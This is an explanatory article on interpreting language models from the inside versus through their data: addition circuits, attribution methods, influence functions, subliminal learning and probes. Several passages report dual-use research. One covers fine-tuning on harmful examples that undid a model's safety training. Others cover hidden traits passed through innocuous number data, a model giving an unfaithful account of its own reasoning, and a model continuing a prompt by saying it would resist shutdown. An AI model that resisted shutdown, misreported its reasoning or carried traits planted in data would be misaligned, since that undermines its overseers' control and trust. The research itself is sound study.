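# Explaining what happens inside a foundation model, as distinct from explaining its data

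## What does it mean to explain a model from the inside?

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as text from across the internet, and then used or adapted for many tasks. Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). The best-known examples are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A data explanation accounts for a model's output in terms of its input or training examples, while an internal explanation accounts for it in terms of the model's own states, parts and operations. Most work on internal explanations is now called mechanistic interpretability.

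### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The computation in between is mostly a matter of adding vectors together. The model looks up a vector for each token, its embedding, and combines it with information about the token's position. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position from which every later part of the network takes its input and to which it adds its output. Each layer then contributes in two steps. Attention heads carry information between positions: a head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, and adds a mixture of information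 from them in those proportions. A feed-forward network, or MLP, then works on each position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector of its own, larger or smaller according to the strength of the response. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the stream at one position after layer $\ell$ is

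$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are the contributions of the attention heads and the feed-forward network. After the last layer $L$, the model turns the stream at the final position into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\leq t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{LN}(h_L)).$$

Here LN rescales the vector, the matrix $W_U$ converts it into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Since the layers only add to the stream, the output of an early component can reach any later one. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components pass information across layers and positions.

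A model's computation involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of the embedding table and of the matrices inside each layer. Training sets them, and they stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers that the model's components produce as it processes a particular input. A model that completes "6+8=" and then "7+5=" uses the same weights for both, but its activations at the final position differ.

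Anyone with a copy of the model can record every weight and activation exactly, but that record is not an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because researchers have a complete formal description of the network and can repeat or alter any run to arbitrary precision, yet typically cannot say how it performs a given task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing information-processing systems: the goal of the computation, the algorithm and representations that achieve it, and the physical implementation. The matrix multiplications belong to the implementation, which researchers already know.

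### What, why and how

The interpretability chapter of the Stanford report, by John Hewitt, Armin Thomas and three colleagues, draws on Marr to separate three questions about a foundation model.

Explaining a model can mean answering three different questions. The first is *what* the model can do, which can be answered from inputs and outputs alone. Psycholinguists, for example, have given language models a grammatical sentence and a version with one specific error, and checked whether the model consistently prefers the correct one. The second is *why* the model produces a certain output. Hewitt and colleagues use "why" only for causes in the data, meaning aspects of the input or of the training examples. The third is *how* the model produces the output, which concerns its internal representations and the mechanisms that operate on them.

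The restricted sense of "why" is a convention that other writers do not follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat every scientific explanation as an answer to a why-question and locate the reason for a model's prediction in its internal mechanisms. The Stanford distinction between "why" and "how" is still useful because answers to the two questions rest on different evidence.

The chapter's example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, adding two small numbers. At the level of *what*, users gave GPT-3 a few worked additions and then two new numbers, and found that it predicted the correct sum with high probability. At the level of *why*, one could look for the parts of the prompt and the training examples that most affected the answer. The parts may be the two numbers and the examples may be additions, but neither is certain. At the level of *how*, one would look for the mechanism that adds this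 particular pair, and ask whether it also adds other pairs and whether it resembles mathematical addition or merely correlates with it. The other two levels can't answer these questions, because a model that had memorised a table of sums and a model that had learned a general procedure could give the same answers and be sensitive to the same digits.

In 2021 Hewitt and colleagues could only "envision" the third level. Researchers have since produced explanations at that level for other models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers on a generalised helix, a curve that winds round periodically as the number grows. On their account, the models add $a$ and $b$ by manipulating the two helices to produce the helix for $a+b$. Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes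 36+59 in a 2025 article in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. One pathway estimates the sum at about 92. Another works out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised entry for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The chapter had warned that a model's explanation of itself is one more fluent output, with no guarantee that it is true.

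### One model or many?

How much of a model we understand after finding its addition mechanism depends on how far it reuses mechanisms across tasks. Hewitt and colleagues describe a spectrum. At one end, a foundation model is a single model that uses a limited set of general mechanisms across tasks, so characterising those mechanisms is enough to understand it. At the other end, it is in effect a large collection of independent experts, and explaining its behaviour on one task need not help explain its behaviour on any other. They doubted, for instance, that the parameters GPT-3 uses for arithmetic could have much to do with those it uses to translate English into French. If mechanisms are independent, every new adaptation of the model needs its own analysis, and nobody knows much about the adaptation until someone has done it.

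Their suggested test was to find the mechanism for addition and then see whether the model also uses it as a step in solving word problems. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, ran a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?". The model computes 6+8=14, as it would for a plain sum, and converts 14 to February in later layers, rather than stepping round the circle in which it represents months. The evidence comes from activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run into another. Inserting a state from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months made the model answer February. In the other direction, states from month questions made the model output the expected sum in over 60% of cases (counting some answers that were exactly 100 too high), and never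 a month. Weekdays and hours gave similar results.

The model's addition depends largely on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's feed-forward neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The analysis also showed where the model went wrong on month questions such as "twenty months after October", which could not be determined from its answers alone. It had often computed the right sum and then failed to turn it into a month.

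Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses a feature in a stranger way. Its internal feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active on tables of astronomical measurements, a column of costs, and an academic citation. The citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implies it was founded just after 1959, and the model was predicting the publication year, 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers swapped in the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

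These results are close to the "one model" end, but they all concern addition. Broader surveys give less clear results. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits, or sets of connected components that carry out a computation, for six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, the circuits overlapped heavily even between unrelated tasks. With one of their two extraction methods, disabling a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. When they built circuits from single neurons, the gap was 29.4 points, so the circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. Whether a model looks like one model or many therefore depends partly on the size of the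 components being counted. A shared component is also weak evidence of a shared algorithm, since some components may be necessary for every task.

A model may use different circuits for different versions of the same task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on 32 variants of four standard tasks, a circuit found on one variant often failed to account for the model's behaviour on another. However, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that, for one type of attention head, 73% of the heads active in a task were the same across two styles of prompt, while the heads active in unrelated tasks often differed.

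There is no general answer yet, so the safe policy is the one in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which is to presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting. An explanation of one output supports a claim about that output only, and each extension to other inputs, tasks or models needs its own test. For example, Feucht and colleagues tested the 28 neurons on new prompt wordings, but they do not claim that other models contain the same mechanism.

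### Three targets of attribution

Many methods, for data and internals alike, work by attribution: they give each candidate cause of an output a score. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, put these methods into one notation. Let $f(x)$ be a model's output for an input $x$ with parts $x_1, \dots, x_d$. Let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$ be the training examples and $c_1, \dots, c_m$ the model's components. Then:

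- $\phi_i(x)$ scores the effect of input part $x_i$ on the output. This is input attribution, which many papers call feature attribution.
- $\psi_j(x)$ scores the effect of training example $x^{(j)}$. This is training data attribution.
- $\gamma_k(x)$ scores the effect of component $c_k$. This is component attribution.

For "6+8=", a high $\phi$ might fall on the token "8", a high $\psi$ on a web page of sums, and a high $\gamma$ on a neuron in layer 18. Zhang and colleagues hold that the three families differ in what they study and share their techniques, which fall mainly into three groups:

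| Technique | Input parts | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Hide a part and rerun the model | Drop an example and retrain the model | Change an activation and continue the run |
| Gradients | Differentiate the output with respect to the input | Compare the loss gradients of the training example and the test input | Multiply a change in an activation by the gradient at that point |
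| Linear approximation | Fit a linear model to outputs with various parts missing | Fit a linear model to outputs after training on various subsets | Fit a linear model to outputs with various components disabled |

Unification is useful in practice because gaps in such a table suggest new methods. Shapley values, a scheme from game theory for dividing credit, already exist for all three targets. Influence functions, which use second derivatives to estimate the effect of dropping a training example, had no counterpart for components, and Zhang and colleagues propose exploring one.

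Zhang and colleagues also set out the opposing view, that these are separate fields which have benefited from developing apart and will continue to do so. Each has its own aims and competing methods. A researcher choosing training data will compare training data attribution with other ways of selecting data, while one who scores a model's components may care more about how that scoring compares with methods for pruning a network. They grant this and see no strong conflict with their position.

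Zhang and colleagues' claim about techniques is convincing as far as scores go. But a component's score measures only how much it mattered, and answering the *how* question also requires knowing what it computed. Zeroing the 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B showed that they matter, but further analysis was needed to show that they form clusters, each of which computes the sum within a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some work on internals, such as sparse autoencoders (networks that break an activation down into a few learned directions), does not fit their three groups of techniques. The counterfactuals also differ, because dropping a training example and retraining produces a different network, whereas changing an activation keeps the weights and alters a single run.

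### Why older definitions did not fit

For some time, the field lacked suitable terms for work on models' internals. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) trace the problem to the most widely cited definition of interpretability, by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which has two categories. A model is transparent if a person can break it down into comprehensible operations, as with a decision tree. Otherwise, one can give post-hoc explanations of its specific outputs, such as a map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier. Neural networks are not transparent, so all work on interpreting them had to count as post-hoc explanation. But researchers who train a probe (a small classifier that predicts a property from activations) or search for a circuit are often trying to learn what the model represents and which operations it acquired in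 training, rather than to explain a specific output.

Davies and Khakzar compared the older methods to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained conduct through stimulus and response and left out mental states. They expected the study of models' internals to bring a change like the "cognitive revolution" of the 1960s, when psychologists turned to mental representation and information processing. They proposed replacing Lipton's second category with two kinds of work, semantic interpretation, which is the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, which is the study of the operations it performs on those representations. They regarded both as complements to explanations of behaviour.

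Ayonrinde and Jaburi later defined mechanistic interpretability more strictly, as producing explanations that are about the model itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a causal chain from input to output, and can be refuted by experiment. They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. Claude 3.5 Haiku's own account of how it adds 36 and 59 is behaviourally faithful, since carrying the 1 does give 95, but its steps don't match the model's activations.

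## What can the data tell us about a model's behaviour?

Input attribution traces a single output to parts of the input, and training data attribution traces it to training examples. A third practice is to describe the training set as a whole, so that users know what kind of material the model learned from.

In *Data-Centric Explanations* (2021), Ariful Anik and Andrea Bunt proposed giving ordinary users descriptions of a system's training data. In their user studies, such descriptions could affect how much people trusted a system and help them judge its fairness. Someone who learns that a face-recognition system was trained mostly on light-skinned faces has good reason to expect more errors on other faces. But the description is the same for every output, so it cannot explain why the system got a particular face wrong. Users of commercial language models often don't have even a general description,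 because developers keep the training data private. Lee, Cho and colleagues point out in *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) that this secrecy also hampers training data attribution.

### Which parts of the input mattered?

The most direct method of input attribution is occlusion, which involves hiding one part of the input, running the model again and recording how much the output changes. For an image classifier, a patch can be covered with a grey square; for a language model, a token can be masked or deleted. Occlusion gives misleading scores when two parts of the input are interchangeable. Suppose a film review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for the model to label it negative. Hiding either word alone leaves the output unchanged, so both words score zero.

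Shapley values avoid this by measuring each part's effect alongside every possible set of the other parts. Let $v(S)$ be the model's output when it has only the parts in the set $S$. With $d$ parts in all, part $i$ scores

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

which is its average contribution when the parts arrive in random order. In the film review, $v$ is 0 with neither word and 1 with either or both. Each word contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each scores ½. The number of sets doubles with every extra part, and SHAP, the most widely used version, therefore approximates the sum.

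Gradient methods need less computation because one backward pass through the network scores every part of the input at once. They differentiate the output with respect to each part (for text, the numbers in each token's embedding) and treat a steep slope as a sign of importance. But a slope describes only the effect of very small changes, and the slopes may be nearly flat when the model already gives its answer a probability close to 1. A variant called integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a path from a blank input to the real one.

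The methods often disagree about the same prediction. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight popular methods, including occlusion, SHAP and several based on gradients, all amount to fitting a simple model to the real one in the neighbourhood of an input. They disagree because they define the neighbourhood and measure the fit differently.

Shapley values also require deciding what it means for a part to be missing. Hugh Chen and colleagues set out the choice in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020). A lender's model might, for example, output an applicant's income and ignore rent, with both measured as differences from the average. One applicant has an income of 10 and a rent of 10, and past applicants with a rent of 10 had an average income of 8.

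One option is to draw a missing value at random from the whole population, regardless of the known value. If only the rent is known, the expected output is then 0, the population average, and the scores are 10 for income and 0 for rent. The other option is to draw the missing value from people similar to the applicant in the value that is known. If only the rent is known, the expected output is now 8, so rent scores ½(8 − 0) + ½(10 − 10) = 4 and income scores ½(10 − 0) + ½(10 − 8) = 6.

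The scores of 10 and 0 are true to the model, which never uses rent, while the scores of 6 and 4 are true to the data, in which rent helps predict income. Chen and colleagues argued that the right choice depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants a different decision needs to know that moving to a cheaper flat won't help, while a biologist looking for genes related to a disease may want credit to spread across correlated genes.

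An explanation that is true to the model requires running the model on combinations of values that rarely occur, such as a high income with a very low rent. This problem is worse for language models. Lee and colleagues warn that masking or replacing tokens creates unnatural inputs, and that the resulting explanations can be unfaithful. The scores may then reflect how the model handles damaged text rather than how it handled the prompt.

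### From leave-one-out to influence functions

Training data attribution starts from a counterfactual: how would this output change if the developers had left one example out of the training set? Let $\theta^*$ be the model's weights after training on all $N$ examples, and let $\theta_{-k}$ be the weights after training again without example $z_k$. The leave-one-out effect of $z_k$ on a test input is

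$$\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_{-k}) - \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts. A positive value means that the example helped. Computing the effect for every example takes $N$ retrainings, which nobody can afford for a large language model.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. Write $\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training set. The derivation begins by giving $z_k$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ in training:

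$$\theta_\varepsilon = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) + \varepsilon\, \mathcal{L}(z_k, \theta)\,\big].$$

Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and $\varepsilon = -1/N$ cancels the example out. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla\bar{\mathcal{L}}(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_k, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

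$$H\,\frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_k, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_k, \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around $\theta^*$. Following this slope in a straight line from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $\varepsilon = -1/N$ gives an estimate of the new weights, and multiplying the change in weights by the gradient of the test loss gives an estimate of the leave-one-out effect:

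$$\theta_{-k} \approx \theta^* + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1}\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_k, \theta^*), \qquad \text{effect} \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla\mathcal{L}(z_k, \theta^*).$$

The test loss can be replaced by another differentiable quantity, including one that measures a component inside the model.

We can check the estimate on a very small model. Suppose the model has one weight, $\theta$, which is also its prediction, and its loss on a training number $z$ is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$. Trained on 2, 4 and 9, it predicts their mean, 5. Without the 9, it would predict 3. Here $H$ is 1 and the gradient at 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, so the estimated new prediction is 5 − 4/3, or about 3.67. The estimated change is in the right direction but only two-thirds as large as the true one, because the formula uses the curvature of the loss on all three numbers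 when only two remain. With $N$ numbers, the estimated change is $(N-1)/N$ of the true one, so for this model the error approaches zero as the dataset grows.

Applying the formula to neural networks raises problems that more data does not fix. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum at which the loss curves upwards in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, note that developers rarely train a network that far, and that its loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual remedy is to add a constant to the diagonal of $H$, but the formula then estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. The leave-one-out effect is itself an imperfect target, because it varies with the randomness of training and misses the effects of groups. If two documents state the same fact, removing either one alone may change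 nothing, just as hiding one of the two damning words in the film review changed nothing.

To build a datamodel, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear model that predicts a trained model's output from a list of zeros and ones recording which examples its subset contained. Each coefficient is the score for one example. Because this takes a great deal of retraining, TRAK approximates the result by transforming the problem into a convex one, which is much easier to solve.

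### How accurate are the scores on language models?

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, using approximations that reduced the compute needed for the Hessian calculation and the training gradients. Influence scores could then be computed for large models, but whether they were accurate was still an open question.

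*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known negative result. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. This undid its safety training, and attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 90% of the time, compared with less than 1% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone. They then used three gradient-based methods to find the training example most responsible for each harmful answer. The methods picked a harmful example between 0.1% and 7.3% of the time, while random choice would have picked one 8% of the time. A simpler method, which looks for training examples whose internal representations resemble the answer's, picked a harmful example 97.7% of the time.

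Researchers have given three reasons why influence functions can fail. Approximating the inverse Hessian introduces errors, fine-tuning may stop before the weights settle, and a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour. The last is the most serious because better approximations would not fix it.

Li and colleagues showed that the harmful examples together caused the harmful behaviour, but they did not retrain the model without individual examples. They counted a method as correct if it picked one of the harmful examples. Comparing representations suits such a test because it finds examples on similar subjects. Lee and colleagues caution that this kind of similarity does not establish causation.

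Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a test with firmer ground truth. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the constant output of a made-up function, so that only known documents could have taught it the answers. Existing gradient methods did badly here too. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the test questions reduced its recall almost to zero. A version of representation similarity that compared the last token's vector in the final layer was weak throughout.

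Yu and colleagues located much of the trouble in the choice of loss. The standard cross-entropy loss on a token to which the model gives probability $p$ is $-\log p$. Its gradient is related to that of another loss, the negative log-odds $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, by

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

A model that has learned a fact thoroughly gives the crucial token a probability close to 1, so the factor $(1-p)$ shrinks the gradient almost to zero at the token that taught the fact. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes what is left. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. For the simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients and ignores the Hessian, recall in one setting rose from 0.01 to 1.00. Across methods and settings, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss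 also improved results by up to 4.9 times on an existing benchmark that checks attributions by retraining. At least part of the earlier failure therefore came from how researchers had applied the formula.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution for pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. They trained small GPT-2-type models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or supported a chosen fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the other model got wrong, so the missing sentences must have mattered. Then they checked what share of the ten highest-scoring sentences for each case contained the pattern or supported the fact. For the use of "there are" with words such as "few", up to 86% did. The share was only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts.

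The low figure for facts may partly reflect how models learn them. Among the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia-trained model, 19% contained both names (such as Paris and France) and 66% contained only one. Some of the sentences with one name may be real causes, since the filter had removed many of those too. For facts that the corpus covered, removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. Removal sometimes helped, as when the model could correctly choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic because "Warsaw" was no longer a competitor. When evidence is this scattered, there may be no short list of responsible documents.

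The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) avoid computing gradients for every training example. They train a small add-on for each of many overlapping subsets of the training data. Each add-on reads the frozen model's activations and shifts the model's outputs roughly as training on that subset would. To explain a test prediction, they measure how much each add-on changes it. They then look for a small set of individual training examples that would account for all these changes, assuming that the examples' effects add up and that few examples matter much.

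STRIDE tested its scores by training models on real subsets of the data and correlating the actual results with those predicted by adding up the scores. For models between 286 million and 1.38 billion parameters, the correlation was weak, between 0.16 and 0.18 where 1 would be perfect, but higher than any rival's in the comparison. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, against an estimated 116 for AirRep, the most accurate rival on the smaller models. More computation improves predictions up to a point. In *dattri-LLM* (2026), whose tests replayed training with one sequence missing, keeping 16 times as many gradient entries improved the correlation for all three models and took two to three times as long.

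### Finding the same words

Looking for training text that resembles the output is much easier. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the trillions of training tokens behind the institute's OLMo models and, within seconds, returns passages that match parts of an answer word for word. It depends on open training data, which few developers provide.

Simple text search does surprisingly well compared with influence functions. In Yu and colleagues' tests, BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method, did well throughout because the invented names appeared in both the questions and the documents. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, BM25 found sentences with reflexive pronouns every time, but did worse than the best influence method on facts and on two of the other three grammatical patterns.

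But a match shows only that the words were in the training data. Dagli and colleagues planted copies of mathematics problems in a training set and then tried to find them. AirRep, which compares learned representations of text, found 89.8% of the copies of problems the model had memorised and 94.2% of the copies of problems it had not, so it was detecting duplicates whether or not they had affected the model.

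### When the cause is invisible in the text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) reported that training text can change a model's behaviour even when it has no apparent relation to that behaviour, so searching for related text finds nothing. They called this subliminal learning. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of random numbers. A student model, usually a copy of the same base model, trains on the numbers without seeing the instruction. The student then becomes more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

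In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models. They kept only the teacher responses made up entirely of three-digit numbers and separators, and trained each student on 10,000 of them. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an artifact of LoRA settings and context. LoRA is a training method that freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix, whose size depends on a number called its rank. The student named a wolf in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32 but in 1% at rank 2, and the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) differed from the one used in training. With no system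 prompt, the rank-32 student named a wolf in 12.9% of its answers.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a reason to think subliminal learning is broader. They produced it in models that had not shown it under the usual LoRA set-up, either by adding tokens to the student's system prompt or by training only the student's embedding table.

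The trait can also pass through a much narrower channel. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a hidden preference for one animal scored them. The students learned only from their own outputs and those scores. In 17 of 48 settings, their preferences moved detectably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, and in several settings the animals the students named did not change.

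The student also does not always acquire the same trait as its teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured changes in a student's preferences among 30 colours, 30 animals or 30 cities. In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, training on numbers from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

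These results show that reading a dataset for suspicious content isn't enough to clear it, but the data may still contain a trace of the trait. Hu and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the teacher's hidden instruction is the system prompt that best predicts the numbers. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt. It first finds a set of vectors that works like a good prompt, then has the model put those vectors into words and keeps the wordings that best predict the data. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, which instead proposed prompts after seeing examples and the scores of earlier attempts, never named the animal. The trace is statistical, and finding it required the gradients of the model that had produced the numbers.

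Influence estimates can find such traces too. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (2026), Brendan Long and Gonçalo Paulo trained a small Llama model on numbers from an ordinary random number generator instead of a teacher model. They estimated how far each number had pushed the model towards naming an elephant as its favourite animal, then trained a fresh copy that ignored the 27% of numbers estimated to push the model hardest against that answer. The share of answers naming an elephant rose from 17% to 80%, while ignoring the same proportion at random left it near 20%.

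The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. No one could have labelled a number "pro-elephant" by studying the dataset, because a number's effect depended on the network trained on it.

### What would a perfect score leave out?

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive use of attribution is to explain to developers why certain examples mattered. But a score alone gives only the size of an effect. Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and the model continued that it would not be shut down or silenced. The training text with the highest score was advice to federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. Even if that score were exactly right, it would not show whether the model had confused two senses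 of "shut down" or had happened to learn something about defiant phrasing from that page.

Suppose someone could retrain a model on every possible subset of its data and so measure exactly how much each example affects its answers. These measurements would provide some evidence about the model's computation. If the answer to 36+59 changed only when one particular page was missing, the model had probably memorised the answer. If it depended slightly on thousands of different sums, the model had probably learned a more general method. But the measurements would not show whether that method was to carry the 1 or to combine a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit, since a model could learn either from the same sums.

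A model that predicts the mean of its training data, here 2, 4 and 9, could work in two ways. One version could store the mean, 5, and output it. Another could store the total, 15, and the count, 3, and divide the total by the count for each prediction. The two versions give the same output for every possible training set, so every training-data score is identical and can't show which version is in use. To tell them apart, someone has to change the stored numbers. Adding 3 to the first number each version stores makes the first version predict 8 and the second predict 6.

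## What information does an internal state hold?

The two versions of the mean-predicting model are easy to tell apart by the numbers they store, but a language model's activations are harder to read. The residual stream at one position is a list of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and a single entry usually means little. Researchers can train a probe to detect a property they have chosen in advance, or pass the activation through the model's own output layer to see which words score highest. Neither method changes the run it is applied to.

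### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the tense of a sentence. She runs the model on sentences labelled "past" or "present" and records the activation $h$ at one layer, say at the last token. A linear probe then computes

$$p(\text{past} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each entry of $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns $w \cdot h + b$ into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ by gradient descent to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences. With more than two labels, a matrix replaces $w$ and a softmax replaces $\sigma$.

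If the probe does much better than guessing on the new sentences, the activation contains information about tense that a weighted sum can extract. Neurons and attention heads also begin by taking weighted sums of the stream, so a later component could extract the tense in one step. Success with a more powerful probe would show less, because a large enough classifier could work out the tense from the raw tokens alone.

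A later component may not actually use the tense. The lender's model, for example, outputs an applicant's income and ignores rent. If a network copied both figures into its activations and then used only the income, a probe for rent would be perfectly accurate, but changing the stored rent would never change the output. Even if the network stored only income, the probe would do better than guessing, because people with higher incomes tend to pay higher rents. A successful probe therefore shows that information is available, but we need an experiment on the model to show that the model uses it.

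The probe may also have learned the task by itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). For a probe that predicts parts of speech, the control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be tag 7. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these tags, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

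Suppose a probe with a hidden layer scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random tags, while a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. Their selectivities, the differences between the two scores, are 5 and 25 points. The linear probe is slightly less accurate but gives better evidence about the model, because it is much worse at memorising arbitrary tags. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate at parts of speech than probes on its second layer, but much less selective, so it was unclear which layer represented parts of speech better. Even a perfectly selective probe could be detecting information that the model does not use.

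### Is the answer settled before the reasoning ends?

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and Harvard University, used probes to find how early in that text the answer is present in the activations. It studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion) on four-option multiple-choice questions.

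Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on random opening portions of the model's reasoning to predict the option it would eventually choose. These probes succeeded, so the information was present even though ordinary linear probes performed near chance at every layer. A linear probe reads one token's activation, but in a long text the evidence about the answer may sit at a few scattered tokens. An attention probe gives each token so far a learned weight and classifies the weighted combination.

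They compared the probes with two other methods. In the first, forced answering, they cut the reasoning off partway and made the model choose an answer at once. In the second, they gave the same partial text to a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which either named the answer the text had reached or replied that there was none yet.

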